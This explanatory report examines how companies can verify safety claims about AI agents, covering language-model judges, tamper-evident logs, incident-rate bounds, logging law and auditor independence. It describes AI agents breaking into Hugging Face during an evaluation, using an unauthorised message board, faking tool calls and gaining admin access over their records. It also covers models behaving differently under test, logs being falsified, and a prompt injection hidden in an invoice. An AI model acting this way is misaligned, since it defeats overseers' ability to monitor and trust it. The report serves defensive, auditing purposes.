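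Like the monitor, an evaluator needs to be measured again when its instructions change, even if the edit looks like an improvement. In *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt*, Commey (2026) added general-purpose rules to the prompt of a small language model that answered questions from supplied documents. The number of answers that passed the paper's checks fell from 26 out of 30 to 9. The tests were small, and the model was not acting as a judge.

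### How well language-model judges find mistakes

*Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a test for judges that assess research agents, which search for information over many steps and write reports. The researchers chose a point in each record of an agent's work, checked that a particular kind of mistake was absent there, and had a language model rewrite only that point to introduce the mistake. Two human annotators confirmed that each altered record contained the intended mistake and no other major one. The test has 472 pairs of original and altered records, of which 140 have a mistake in the agent's reasoning, 132 in its use of tools and 200 in the final report.

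Fourteen language models scored the two versions of each pair separately. A judge succeeded if it gave the clean version a strictly higher score.

| Where the mistake was | Best judge | Pairs scored correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Use of tools | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Final report | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Giving both versions the same score counted as a failure, so a judge could score below 50% without doing worse than random guessing. Such ties are common when judges use a short scale. Qwen3-32B scored 0% on reasoning mistakes, which could mean that it gave equal scores to every pair. For a company that wants to catch violations, though, a tie still means that the judge missed the mistake.

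A good result on one kind of mistake also did not reliably predict a good result on others. Claude Opus 4.7 succeeded on 53.0% of the pairs with tool mistakes but only 19.3% of those with reasoning mistakes. So if the coding-agent company validates its grader on forbidden commands, it learns little about whether the grader would notice an agent misreading its instructions.

These percentages are not sensitivities, so the company cannot put them into the correction formula. The test shows whether a judge ranks a clean record above a flawed one, not how often it raises a false alarm on a clean record. The mistakes were also artificial, the agents were doing research rather than coding, and developers have released stronger models since. But the mistakes were single, local and plausible, as many real violations would be, and a company could copy the design with its own agent's sessions.

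### How scoring rules change the result

The judges' results depended heavily on how Wang and colleagues asked for the scores. Gemini 3.1 Pro succeeded on 12.5% of the pairs when it gave each report one overall score without a list of criteria, and on 56.9% when it judged the same reports in small pieces against set criteria. A success rate for Gemini 3.1 Pro as a judge would therefore mean little without a description of the scoring procedure.

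Judging in small pieces helped every model in this comparison, but it could cause the coding-agent company's grader to flag more clean sessions. If the grader examined 100 steps in each session and had a 1-in-1,000 chance of wrongly flagging each clean step, independently of the other steps, it would flag almost 10% of clean sessions. The company would have to measure specificity for whole sessions under the new procedure.

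A good total score can also hide a serious mistake. *Evaluating Metrics for Safety with LLM-as-Judges* (Clegg, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025) shows this with an imaginary clinic that assesses patients before surgery. One language-model agent summarises the risks as an anaesthetist, and others do so as specialists, such as a cardiologist. A judge compares the anaesthetist's summary with each specialist's and gives a score out of 100: 30 points each for coverage of the specialist's risks and handling of critical items, 20 for correctness, and 10 each for the order of priorities and the recommended actions.

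If the anaesthetist agent misses one major critical item, it can score at most 12 out of 30 for critical items. With full marks for everything else, its summary would still score 82, which the scheme grades as medium agreement. Clegg and colleagues therefore add a rule that any such miss limits the total to 69, a low grade, and sends the case to a human.

The extra rule fails if both agents omit the same fact. Clegg and colleagues give the example of bleomycin, a cancer drug that can leave a patient's lungs vulnerable to high levels of oxygen for years. If neither the anaesthetist agent nor the specialist agent mentions that the patient once took it, the rule has nothing to compare, and the score can be high even though the patient is in danger.

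They also found that the judge's account of its own scoring was unreliable. It described coverage as the number of matching risks divided by the total, but its prompt did not specify that calculation. The prompt included an instruction to "penalise" inaccuracies but did not specify by how much. Clegg and colleagues analysed what a safety case would need and did not measure how often the judge was wrong. They conclude that critical uses need explicitly defined measures, traceable evidence and calculations done in ordinary software. The company could follow this advice by having its grader quote the command behind each suspected violation, while a program counts the violations and applies the threshold.

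A faulty check can distort a comparison even if the scoring rule is clear. Lee and colleagues consider a judge that accepts 30% of incorrect answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. If a system's true accuracy rises from 50% to 90%, its measured accuracy rises only from 60% to 84%. The judge overrates the weaker version and underrates the stronger one, so a 40-point gain looks like 24 points. The same arithmetic applies to automated software tests that reject some correct programs and accept some wrong ones.

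### Trusting a single verdict

A correction formula can correct an overall rate but cannot identify which verdicts are wrong. In the earlier example, about 41% of the grader's flags were false alarms, so the company would need other evidence before suspending an agent or blaming an engineer over one flagged session.

A common remedy is to ask several models and take a majority vote. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (Ba, Mancenido and Pan, 2026) examined such votes on five benchmarks, with panels of 5 to 17 models. The majority was wrong on 19% to 37% of the items. In one case from Chatbot Arena, a collection of human preferences between chatbot answers, every judge chose one answer, but the human had preferred the other.

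Ba and colleagues propose a risk score for individual verdicts that needs no correct answers to calculate. It combines these signals:

- how close the panel as a whole is to undecided
- how uncertain each judge is, and how far its confidence departs from what the other judges' answers would predict
- how much the judges' preferences shift when the two answers swap places or the marking instructions change.

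Only the third signal exposed the mistake that all the judges made, because their preference was unusually sensitive to the order of the answers. Some benchmarks lacked the data for this signal.

Accepting only the half of the verdicts with the lowest risk scores reduced the error rate from 23% to 6% on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and from 34% to 20% on Chatbot Arena. One in five accepted verdicts on Chatbot Arena was therefore still wrong. The score ranks verdicts by risk but does not give the probability that any one is wrong. Ba and colleagues warn that a low score does not guarantee a correct verdict, especially when judges share an error.

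The company's engineers could use the score to decide which sessions to read first. They would also have to keep reading a random sample, because if they read only the sessions that look risky, they couldn't estimate how often the grader is wrong about the ones that look safe.

### A simple verifier instead

Some judgements don't need a language model. Tan proposes dividing engineering work into units and choosing how to accept each unit's results. If a reliable program can check a unit's result, an untrusted AI system can produce it, as when conventional software tests designs that an AI system proposed.

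This arrangement depends on two conditions. The verifier must be sound, meaning that everything it accepts satisfies the written rule. The rule must also capture what people require, which Tan calls fidelity. Suppose a company forbids its agent to use production passwords, and writes a program that flags any session in which the agent opens the password file. The program may do this without error, but if the agent can also read a password from a running process, the rule misses part of the requirement, and testing the program against the rule won't reveal the gap.

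Tan tried the framework on the structural analysis of part of an aircraft wing, divided into 17 units. An AI system wrote a program that generated the part's geometry, which passed all 23 automatic checks on the first attempt. Later in the analysis, some calculated stresses were within their limits, but the evidence that the calculation was accurate enough fell short of a standard set in advance. The procedure therefore referred these results to an engineer instead of counting them as passes. Tan ran this single case himself and does not claim it shows that the whole workflow is dependable. It does illustrate the useful practice of not counting a favourable number as evidence until the conditions for trusting it are met.

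The framework also allows a statistical gate, which accepts results based on a score with a measured error rate. The company's grader is closer to this kind of gate. The measured rate applies to one population of cases and one version of the AI that produces them, and it does not establish with certainty whether any individual result is correct.

Simple verifiers, like the address check, cover little, so a company that relied on them alone might report excellent results while missing violations that take judgement to detect. Tan proposes using different methods for different units, and the company could divide its scope in the same way. Short programs could search the records for changes outside the named repositories, requests to unapproved servers and changes to the agent's own permissions. These programs would still have an impact of TI2 under the car industry's scheme, because they could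 miss a violation, but they would be much easier to validate than the grader.

The grader would then handle questions such as whether the agent changed more code than its task required. For those questions, the company could estimate the total number of violations by dividing the number that engineers have confirmed by the grader's sensitivity, measured on staged examples of the same kind. The estimate would not cover kinds of violation that nobody had thought to stage.

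## What can logs prove, and what does an empty log show?

Logs can prove that something happened more easily than they can prove that it didn't. If the coding-agent company finds a genuine record of its agent using a production password, it knows the agent used one. If it finds no such record, either the agent never used one or the record is missing. The grader and the simple search programs read only the log store, so their results cannot show which is true.

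A log can support a claim about an agent only if it is complete, identifies the agent's version and is protected from being altered later. Its records must also match what happened and when. Without reliable times, engineers can't tell whether a human approved a change before or after the agent made it.

Engineers have well-established methods for protecting records against later change, but these do little to secure the other properties.

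### How chained hashes reveal a change

A cryptographic hash is a short fingerprint of a piece of data. Changing one character of the data produces a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second record with the same hash as the first. *aiAuthZ* (2026) describes a system that decides whether AI agents may use particular tools, and that links the records of its decisions in a chain:

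1. The system gives each new record the next sequence number, n.
2. It calculates a hash from the previous record's hash, the sequence number and the contents of the new record.
3. It stores this hash with the record.

If H is the hash function, the hash of record n is

hₙ = H(hₙ₋₁, n, contents of record n).

To check the log, a program starts at the first record, recalculates each hash and compares it with the stored one. Suppose somebody edits record 40 of 100 to hide a forbidden command. The stored hash of record 40 no longer matches its contents. If they replace that hash too, record 41 fails the check, because its hash depends on record 40's original hash. To hide the edit, they have to recalculate every hash from 40 to 100.

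Anyone who controls the whole log can rewrite it without being detected. *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes a system for screening AI agents' genetic designs, warns that its own hash chain reveals accidental damage and tampering by people without special access, but not a rewrite by an administrator. An administrator could also delete the last 50 records of a 100-record log. The remaining 50 would still form a valid chain, and a reader could not tell that the log had ever been longer.

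A company can make tampering with its log detectable by regularly giving another party the latest hash and the number of records. If an administrator later rewrites or shortens the log, it will no longer match the hash and count the other party holds. The other party doesn't need to see the records. This protects only what the company logged before sending the hash and count, so if it sends them once a day, an administrator has up to a day to alter new records unnoticed.

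Append-only storage makes logs harder to rewrite because it accepts new records but blocks changes and deletions. But *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) points out that outsiders still have to trust the company if it also administers the storage.

A hash chain can allow a company to delete personal data. In the *aiAuthZ* system, the hashes cover fingerprints of the sensitive contents, so the operator can erase the contents and still verify the chain.

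### Why an intact chain can be missing an event

All these methods protect a record only after it has entered the log. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a tamper-evident recorder for AI agents and states that completeness is not a goal. The recorder protects the events it receives, but it may not receive them all.

| What went wrong | Does the chain alone reveal it? | Does a chain with an earlier outside copy reveal it? | Does an independent record of the same action reveal it? |
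|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody edited an old record and left the later hashes alone | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator rewrote the chain from an old record onwards | No | Yes | Yes |
| An administrator deleted records made before the outside copy | No | Yes | Yes |
| The agent's software recorded an action falsely | No | No | Yes |
| The agent's software never recorded an action | No | No | Yes |

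*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives a short proof of the last row. Suppose an agent sends two emails in March, both with a person's approval, and its software logs both. Now suppose it also sends a third email without approval, and the software doesn't log it. The log, its hashes, its signatures and any outside copies are identical in both cases. Inferring from this material alone that a person approved every email would be wrong in the second case, so the only safe conclusion is that the log cannot show whether every email was approved.

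In *Hearsay*, Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) added a hash chain to the log of a harness, the software that runs an agent, carries out its tool calls and usually writes its log. They made the harness falsify the log as it ran. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification in all 28. They also examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the software that wrote it.

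Records also go missing without any tampering. In 19 of 28 ordinary runs with one model, SWE-agent, a widely used harness for coding agents, left tool calls the model had made out of its logs. The harness rejected any reply that contained several tool calls or an argument it did not accept, and it logged neither the reply nor the rejection. A company would need those records to know what its agent attempts as well as what it does.

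Reading a log carefully is a poor substitute for checking it against a second record. Dai and colleagues altered one place in each of 115 logs and asked AI models and human readers whether anyone had changed them. Claude Sonnet 5 flagged 49% of the altered logs and 5% of the originals as changed. Gemini 3.1 Pro flagged 85% of the altered logs but also 42% of the originals. Human readers, deciding by majority vote in groups of three, flagged 37% of the altered logs and 10% of the originals.

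Dai and colleagues got much better results by keeping a second log, outside the harness's control, of everything that passed between the harness and the model, and of every program started and file changed. A program then compared the two logs, treating entries missing from the harness's log as omissions and entries found only there as inventions or alterations. With the rules fixed in advance, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations in runs with a model from another company. It raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered logs, although it did find tool calls that SWE-agent had not recorded in 15 of them.

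The outside log also has gaps. In another experiment, the harness changed a failed software test into a pass before either the model or the log received the result, so the log of model traffic recorded the false pass. The log of running programs exposed the change in all 11 runs where it happened, because it included the failure code the test program had returned. A second log therefore helps only with actions that pass through the point where it records.

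The coding-agent company may already have several such points. Its network gateway, password store and code repository could each keep a record that the agent cannot write to. If the gateway records four outside requests and the agent's log has only three, an engineer knows that a record is missing and where to look.

### Whether the records answer the question

Even a complete log may not contain the fact that a claim depends on. Zhao therefore asks the organisation making a claim to specify, before anyone reads the records, the exact policy and its version, the actions and period covered, the records that would settle the claim and who writes them, and the rule for reaching a verdict.

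In Zhao's invented example, a firm states that "a person approves every external email" its agent sends. The version that an auditor can check covers emails with attachments sent in March. Each email must fall within a permission that names the recipient and the file, and a person must have approved that permission beforehand. The auditor compares the agent's log with the logs of the server that issues permissions and the gateway that delivers the mail.

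For one email, all three logs are consistent, so it meets the policy. For another, the agent's log shows that somebody clicked "confirm" in the chat window, but the permission server's complete log contains no matching permission. That email alone contradicts the claim. For a third, the firm lost an hour of the server's log while moving it to new storage. The permission may or may not have existed, so Zhao calls the verdict undecidable and requires the auditor to name the missing record. None of the logs shows what the person who clicked "confirm" understood.

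*DEMM-Bench* (Solozobov, June 2026) tests how well simple checks recognise when records are insufficient to answer a question. It contains 64 synthetic cases, each with a decision by an AI agent, a set of records and a question, such as who acted, on whose authority, under which policy or with which model version. Eight cases have complete records. In the other 56, Solozobov removed something needed to answer the question, such as the approvals or the policy, or made the records disagree about who acted.

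| Reason for accepting the records | Cases accepted | Cases wrongly accepted |
|---|---|---|
| A trace of the decision exists | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| A record has a valid format | 56 of 64 | 48 (75%) |
| A ledger entry or similar signed record exists | 40 of 64 | 32 (50%) |
| A full checklist of documents exists | 8 of 64 | 0 |
| A validator for that type of record passes it | 8 of 64 | 0 |

When the policy was missing, the first three checks still accepted every case. Solozobov also tried a program that assesses each needed fact separately. It never accepted insufficient records, but it classified only 56% of the individual facts correctly. It scored lowest, 25%, on the coding-agent company's main question, which is what the agent had requested, what it was allowed to do and what it did.

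The percentages don't measure how often real records fall short, because Solozobov chose the mix of cases and wrote the rules that generated the correct answers. A check that rejected everything would also have had no wrong acceptances. The benchmark does demonstrate a mistake an auditor could easily make, which is to mark a requirement as met because a signed log exists, without checking what the log contains.

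### The records behind a real investigation

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes how three researchers from METR, which evaluates AI models, and Redwood Research, a safety research group, spent six days at OpenAI trying to reconstruct the agents' behaviour.

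They had more than 70,000 messages and files from a message board that the agents had set up without permission, and about 1,300 transcripts, each showing one agent's actions and reasoning. They could establish from these records that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack. They could also trace many messages to the agents that wrote and read them, but the records were imperfect in every respect that matters for a safety case.

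The transcripts included approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions. The researchers estimated the action times and checked their method against 20 exact times that OpenAI retrieved.

To test coverage, the researchers picked 100 messages at random from the board and searched the transcripts for the action that had posted each one. They concluded that their transcripts came from agents responsible for well over 95% of the board's activity, but captured only a little over 90% of it, because most transcripts had small gaps. The check was possible because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It could not reveal communication elsewhere that left no trace in either record, although the researchers did find some communication on other platforms.

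The transcripts' contents were not always accurate either. In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, agents had faked tool calls, so the transcript showed one command while a different one ran. All the fakes the researchers found were small, obvious tests. They looked for subtler ones and found none, but could not rule them out.

Agents may also have altered existing records. By the time OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, agents had gained administrator access to the computers that hosted it. METR considers material changes to the board unlikely but cannot rule them out.

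Most transcripts were too long for people to read in full, so the researchers relied heavily on AI agents to analyse them. One of these agents missed a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and the researchers did not notice for some time. An investigation of this size therefore depends on automated evaluators as well as logs, and is subject to the evaluators' errors.

A transcript cannot show what an agent would have done in other circumstances. The Decoder reports that, to investigate an incident thoroughly, METR wants to run the same models in similar situations. In this case, the researchers could not run the model behind about 95% of the agents because OpenAI had deactivated it and restricted access.

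### The arithmetic of an empty log

Suppose the coding-agent company logs 10,000 sessions and its monitor flags no incidents (sessions in which the agent went outside its scope). By the formula for statistical testing, the 95% upper bound on the rate of flagged incidents is about 3 in 10,000, because at that rate there would be only a 5% chance of seeing none.

If tests have shown that the monitor catches 60% of incidents, the company can divide its upper bound for detected incidents, about 3 in 10,000 sessions, by 0.6 to get an upper bound of about 5 in 10,000 for all incidents. That would support its claim that fewer than one session in a thousand is out of scope.

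Suppose the agent ran another 2,500 sessions that never reached the log store, and nobody knows why. The cause could be a harmless network fault, or the agent could have stopped the logging in exactly the sessions where it broke the rules. The log contains no information about these sessions, so in the worst case all 2,500 were incidents.

| What the bound covers | 95% upper bound |
|---|---|
| Flagged incidents in logged sessions | about 3 in 10,000 |
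| All incidents in logged sessions | about 5 in 10,000 |
| All incidents in all 12,500 sessions | about 20% |

Without making an assumption about the missing sessions, the company can rule out only rates above 20%, so the 20% is an upper bound, not an estimate of the true rate.

Random sampling would avoid the problem. If a program outside the agent's control had chosen at random which 10,000 of the 12,500 sessions to log, the unlogged sessions would differ from the logged ones only by chance. The bound of 5 in 10,000 would then apply to the agent's sessions in general.

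If the records are already missing, the company can take a random sample of the unlogged sessions and reconstruct them from other sources, such as the network gateway and the code repository. If engineers reliably reconstruct 300 of them and find no incidents, they can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of the missing sessions contained one. The overall bound then falls from 20% to about 0.24%. Lowering it to 0.1% would take about 1,000 reconstructed sessions, again with no incidents. Both overall bounds combine two separate 95% bounds, so their guaranteed confidence is only 90%.

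The calculation also assumes that the logged sessions are independent, that the incident rate is constant and that the company knows the monitor's catch rate. Any of these assumptions could be wrong.

Sessions are not independent if one agent can influence another, as happened on the message board. Suppose the 10,000 sessions ran in 100 groups of 100, and the sessions in each group tend to go wrong together. The company then has only about 100 independent observations, and the bound on flagged incidents rises from 3 in 10,000 to about 3 in 100.

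The rate may change if the agent gets harder tasks or wider permissions, even if the model stays the same. A bound calculated from small bug fixes is weak evidence of the rate in a month when the agent moves a database.

The catch rate is usually estimated from staged incidents. If the monitor caught 60 out of 100, its true catch rate could plausibly be as low as 51%, which raises the bound to about 6 in 10,000. If it caught 6 out of 10, the rate could be as low as 30%, which raises the bound to about 10 in 10,000, double the original bound, and leaves no margin in the company's claim.

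Reports that nothing went wrong are often published before anyone can do this arithmetic. In a post about its own security on 31 August, METR (2026) wrote that an initial scan had found "no evidence" of agents hacking third parties during its evaluations, and promised more detail. To calculate a bound from this statement, a reader would need to know how many evaluations the scan covered and what share of such hacks it would have detected.

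### Operating history and "proven in use"

Safety standards allow engineers to use a good operating record as evidence under strict conditions, an approach usually called "proven in use". ISO 26262, the road-vehicle standard, lets a carmaker reuse a component based on its service history if the component and its use are the same or very similar. The history should include about 12 million hours at the lowest automotive integrity level (A), or about 1.2 billion at the highest (D), without an incident that could have compromised a safety goal.

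These figures come from the same kind of calculation as the company's bound, but with 70% confidence instead of 95%. If incidents occurred at the level A limit of one per 10 million hours, the chance of seeing none in 12 million hours would be about 30%. If the company's 10,000 sessions lasted half an hour each, they would total 5,000 hours. The car standard does not apply to a coding agent, but the comparison shows how little experience 10,000 sessions represent.

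IEC 61508, the general standard behind safety integrity levels, accepts a component as proven in use only if its functions are restricted and clearly specified. The evidence must come from one specific configuration, in conditions close enough to those of the new application. An annex on calculating reliability from operating history adds that past demands must be distributed like future ones, runs must be independent, and some mechanism must detect any failure that occurs.

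Most of these conditions would be hard to meet with a coding agent. Its task is broad, its work changes from week to week, and a monitor that catches 60% of incidents falls far short of detecting every failure. A model update also creates a different configuration. Engineers can't normally show that the update left the relevant behaviour unchanged, so the company would have to start counting again.

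This makes version numbers in the log important. Suppose the 10,000 clean sessions came from four model versions, with 2,500 from each. For the current version alone, the bound on flagged incidents is about 12 in 10,000, and the bound on all incidents is about 20 in 10,000, which is twice what the company's claim allows. If the records don't identify the version, the company cannot calculate either bound for the current version.

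After an update, a company can't add the old version's incident-free sessions to the new total unless it has an argument that the update did not make incidents more likely. This applies even though a new model often behaves much like the old one. The old records are still useful for choosing what to test, and the company can give the new version a sample of past tasks and compare the results.

### Logging duties under the EU AI Act

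Article 12 of the EU AI Act will soon require high-risk AI systems to "technically allow for the automatic recording of events (logs)" throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify dangerous situations and substantial modifications, and monitor the system in use. Article 19 will require providers, the organisations that put systems on the market, to keep the logs they control for a period suited to the system's purpose, normally at least six months. Article 26 sets the same minimum for logs controlled by deployers, the organisations that use the system.

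The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed these duties. According to the law firm Cuatrecasas in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone high-risk systems, in fields such as employment and education, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The European Commission had wanted to link the delay to the readiness of supporting measures such as standards. The final law has fixed dates instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman (2026) notes, so the duties could begin before the standards are ready.

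Two logging standards are close to completion. In June, *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that the international standard, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft and that the European one, prEN 18229-1, had gone out for comment. In late September, Zhao found that the international standard was still a final draft and the European one was awaiting approval.

The May draft of the European standard, CEN-CENELEC's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), has sections on choosing which events to log, reviewing that choice over time, and storing and protecting the records. It relies on ISO/IEC 24970 for some of its requirements. The events it covers include those that help people analyse hazardous situations and those that may indicate a substantial modification of the system.

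Whether these duties apply to an AI agent depends on how it is used, and a coding agent inside a software company would often fall outside the high-risk categories. Zhao points out that even for a high-risk system, Article 12 does not specify which records would settle a particular claim or who should write them. A provider might therefore meet the duty to record events with a log written entirely by the agent's own software, yet still be unable to show that the log is complete.

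## Which outside evaluators are held to a standard?

Organisations that test AI models for developers do not have to meet any common standard. In *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, evaluators told the US public broadcaster NPR that no standards cover how they work with AI companies or what their reports must include. This matters if the coding-agent company hires an outside organisation to check its monitor, log store and grader, and then cites the report in its safety case.

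A reader of an outside evaluator's report would want to know about the evaluator's competence, independence and access. Competence is the ability to run the right tests properly and to know how often their results are wrong. Independence is the freedom to report bad news without suffering for it. Access is what the evaluator may see and do, which can range from typing questions into the finished product to reading training records and interviewing staff. An evaluator may be strong in one area and weak in another. For example, a university team with no ties to a developer may have to work with the public product, while a contractor based in the developer's office may be less independent because it hopes for another contract.

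### How accreditation works elsewhere

Testing laboratories have an international standard for competence, ISO/IEC 17025. A national accreditation body sends assessors to examine a laboratory's staff, equipment, methods and records. The laboratory must estimate the uncertainty of its results, manage threats to its impartiality and show that its methods suit their purpose. Accreditation applies only to listed tests, so a laboratory accredited to measure lead in water may not be accredited to measure pesticides.

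A report from an accredited laboratory is good evidence that competent people ran a known test on a particular item, but not that they chose the right test or that the item is safe. For AI models, test results are unusually weak evidence of safety. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR that it is very difficult to ensure that results reveal much beyond the specific settings of the test. Evaluators also worry that models increasingly recognise tests and change their behaviour to pass them. A laboratory could therefore test the coding agent flawlessly and still be unable to say how it will behave on the company's servers.

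ISO/IEC 42006 applies to the bodies that certify companies under ISO/IEC 42001, the standard for AI management systems, and sets requirements for their auditors' competence and impartiality. An accreditation body checks the certifier, the certifier checks the company's management system, and the company checks its own models. The resulting certificate is evidence only about management, because a company can get one without anyone outside it having tested its monitor.

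### Grading three kinds of independence

Auditors usually treat independence as a yes-or-no question about money and reporting lines. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) proposes a protocol that grades it on three scales from 0 to 3. "Substrate" in the title means the technology an AI system depends on, including its model, tools, safety filters and hosting.

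| Grade | Principal: who audits | Substrate: on what technology | Evidence: with what records |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The AI agent itself, or the people who run it | The same model version, instructions, filters, tools and hosting as the audited system | The agent's own account |
| 1 | A second team in the same organisation and reporting line | A different model version, but shared tools, filters or hosting | Logs under the provider's control |
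| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited company hires and pays | A different model family, vendor and set of tools, with at most a shared cloud service | Signed records in a log that outsiders witness |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party, such as a regulator, appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared trained component, and a separate route to the data | Records from secure hardware that proves which software produced them |

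The overall grade is the lowest of the three. If a company won't disclose which models and tools are involved, the substrate grade cannot exceed 1.

One of Ghanem and Al-Bander's examples is an AI agent that matches invoices with purchase orders and deliveries. An internal audit team checks the agent's work with a second agent from the same model family, using the provider's logs. The principal grade is 1, because the team is separate but belongs to the same organisation. The substrate grade is 0, because the agents share a model family and the software that connects them to the data. The evidence grade is 1, because an operator could rewrite the logs. The overall grade is therefore 0, the same as if the first agent had audited itself. If a supplier hides an instruction in an invoice note and it fools the first agent, it will probably fool the second too.

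The beta factor, a reliability engineering term for the share of failures that have a common cause, can be used to estimate the effect of shared technology. Suppose each agent misses 10% of faults and 90% of those misses have a common cause. The second agent then catches only about 10% of what the first one missed. If the audit team reports 60% of what the second agent catches, the audit reveals about 6% of the faults the first agent missed. If the second agent uses another vendor's model, the assumed common share falls to 46%, and the second agent catches about half of what the first one missed.

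The 46% comes from a study in which nine language-model judges, from seven model families, carried about as much information as two independent judges. If the judges' misses have a correlation of ρ, the number of independent opinions from n judges is

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ].

Nine AI judges provide about as much evidence as two independent judges when the correlation between them (ρ) is about 0.44. At that correlation, a panel of any size is equivalent to at most about 2.3 independent judges, so a panel of AI judges can be much weaker evidence than its size suggests.

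Ghanem and Al-Bander's model suggests that hiring an outside firm can matter less than changing the technology. In it, an outside firm that uses the audited company's own model family finds 8.9% of the hardest kind of fault, compared with 51.6% for an internal team with different models and better records. These percentages don't measure how any real audit performs, because Ghanem and Al-Bander chose most of their inputs instead of measuring them. They also acknowledge that a high grade for a badly designed audit amounts only to "well-attested irrelevance".

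### When a company's own model does the rating

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development its model Claude "leads" under human supervision. In September 2026, the company reported that the share had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. Anthropic noted that its own models made the ratings.

Under the protocol, the principal grade is 0, because the company assessed itself. The substrate grade is 0 or 1, depending on whether the rating model was the same version as the one it rated. If Anthropic hired an outside firm to run the same rating model over the same records, the principal grade would rise to 2, but the ratings could be the same. If Claude's records exaggerate its contribution to a project, another copy of Claude may accept the exaggeration. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite research in which language-model judges preferred text they would have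 written themselves.

A constant bias in the ratings would distort the level of Claude's share more than its trend. If the raters always doubled the share, the true August figure would be 13%, still well above February's. But if Anthropic switched to a more generous rating model between February and August, the switch could explain part of the rise. Outside researchers could check this by judging a random sample of projects themselves and comparing their answers with the model's, as the coding-agent company would do with its grader.

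METR has published an outside assessment of how much AI is speeding up Anthropic's model development. The assessment raised concern about how close leading companies are to having AI build more powerful models on its own, according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

### What laws and pledges ask of evaluators

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025), which developers may sign to show that they comply with the EU AI Act, sets requirements for outside evaluators. Signatories agree to have outside evaluators test models that could pose systemic risks, in addition to testing the models themselves. The evaluators need relevant expertise and good information security, and must not depend on the developer financially or take direction from it. Developers should also give them adequate access and time, and the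 Code suggests that 20 business days will be enough for most evaluations.

A developer is exempt from using outside evaluators if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if the developer searched early and found nobody qualified. The developer makes the first judgement about who is qualified, because the Code does not set up an accreditation scheme.

Illinois's SB 315 introduces annual audits from 2028. A yearly audit would catch changes made after release, which a single review before release could not. Its value as evidence will depend on who appoints and pays the auditor and which records the auditor can demand.

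California legislators have proposed regulating AI auditors. The 2025 text of AB 1405 would make them enrol with a state agency before carrying out audits that state law requires, and would give the public a way to report misconduct. Enrolment would make auditors easier to identify and hold to account, but it would not test their skill. An early version of SB 813, also from 2025, would have let the state's attorney general designate private bodies to certify AI systems. Certification would have rewarded developers with a defence in some lawsuits, though a certifier that competes for their business has a reason to be lenient.

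Older laws tend to address only whom the auditor answers to. New York City has required independent bias audits of automated hiring tools since 2023, but Ghanem and Al-Bander point out that its definition of independence covers only that relationship. An auditor could meet the definition while using the same model as the hiring tool and relying on logs that the vendor can edit.

The voluntary White House Accord of 29 September 2026 has no legal force. NPR reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia pledged to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" to assess their safety practices. A company could meet the pledge as worded by hiring a consultancy that it selects, pays and supervises. Under the protocol, that consultancy would receive a principal grade of 2, but the pledge's wording is not enough to determine its substrate or evidence grade.

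### Standards from inside the field

Several evaluation organisations have adopted AEF-1, a set of minimum operating conditions from the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. In it, the forum asks evaluators to disclose the conditions they worked under and any conflicts of interest. SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests what models can do in biology, made such a disclosure about OpenAI's Astra model. OpenAI had agreed to five business days of testing before release. SecureBio received four, although according to AEF-1 an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. SecureBio had already reduced the scope of its work.

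AEF-1 let readers see how little time SecureBio had, although it did not get SecureBio more. Anyone who cites the results in a safety case can then limit their claims accordingly. The standard has its own conflict of interest, because the forum's chair, Conrad Stosz, is also head of governance at Transluce, an evaluator that reports against AEF-1. People in many professions write their own standards, but an outside body usually checks compliance too.

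The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, another nonprofit, has proposed four "AI assurance levels" that range from audits of limited length to continuous checks designed to withstand deception. As with the protocol's grades, readers could use these levels to judge how much an audit could have found. No accreditation body applies them.

Developers are writing guidance too. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends ways to design evaluations and is meant to inform future standards. In September OpenAI named four areas it wants outside assessors to examine and set out seven principles for their work. According to Constantin's *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (2026), one principle is that a company should have time to fix problems before publication. This is reasonable for a security flaw that others could exploit,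 but it means the public may learn of a problem only after the developer has prepared its response.

### OpenAI's agreements with four assessors

In September 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced agreements with four organisations. OpenAI linked these agreements to its commitments under the White House Accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

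| Assessor | Remit | Access |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert the controls on them, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months, with selected models, training data, monitoring records and approved staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training that rewards a model for its results), and a review of monitoring whose scope was still under discussion | For the training run, intermediate versions of the model, transcripts and monitoring records |
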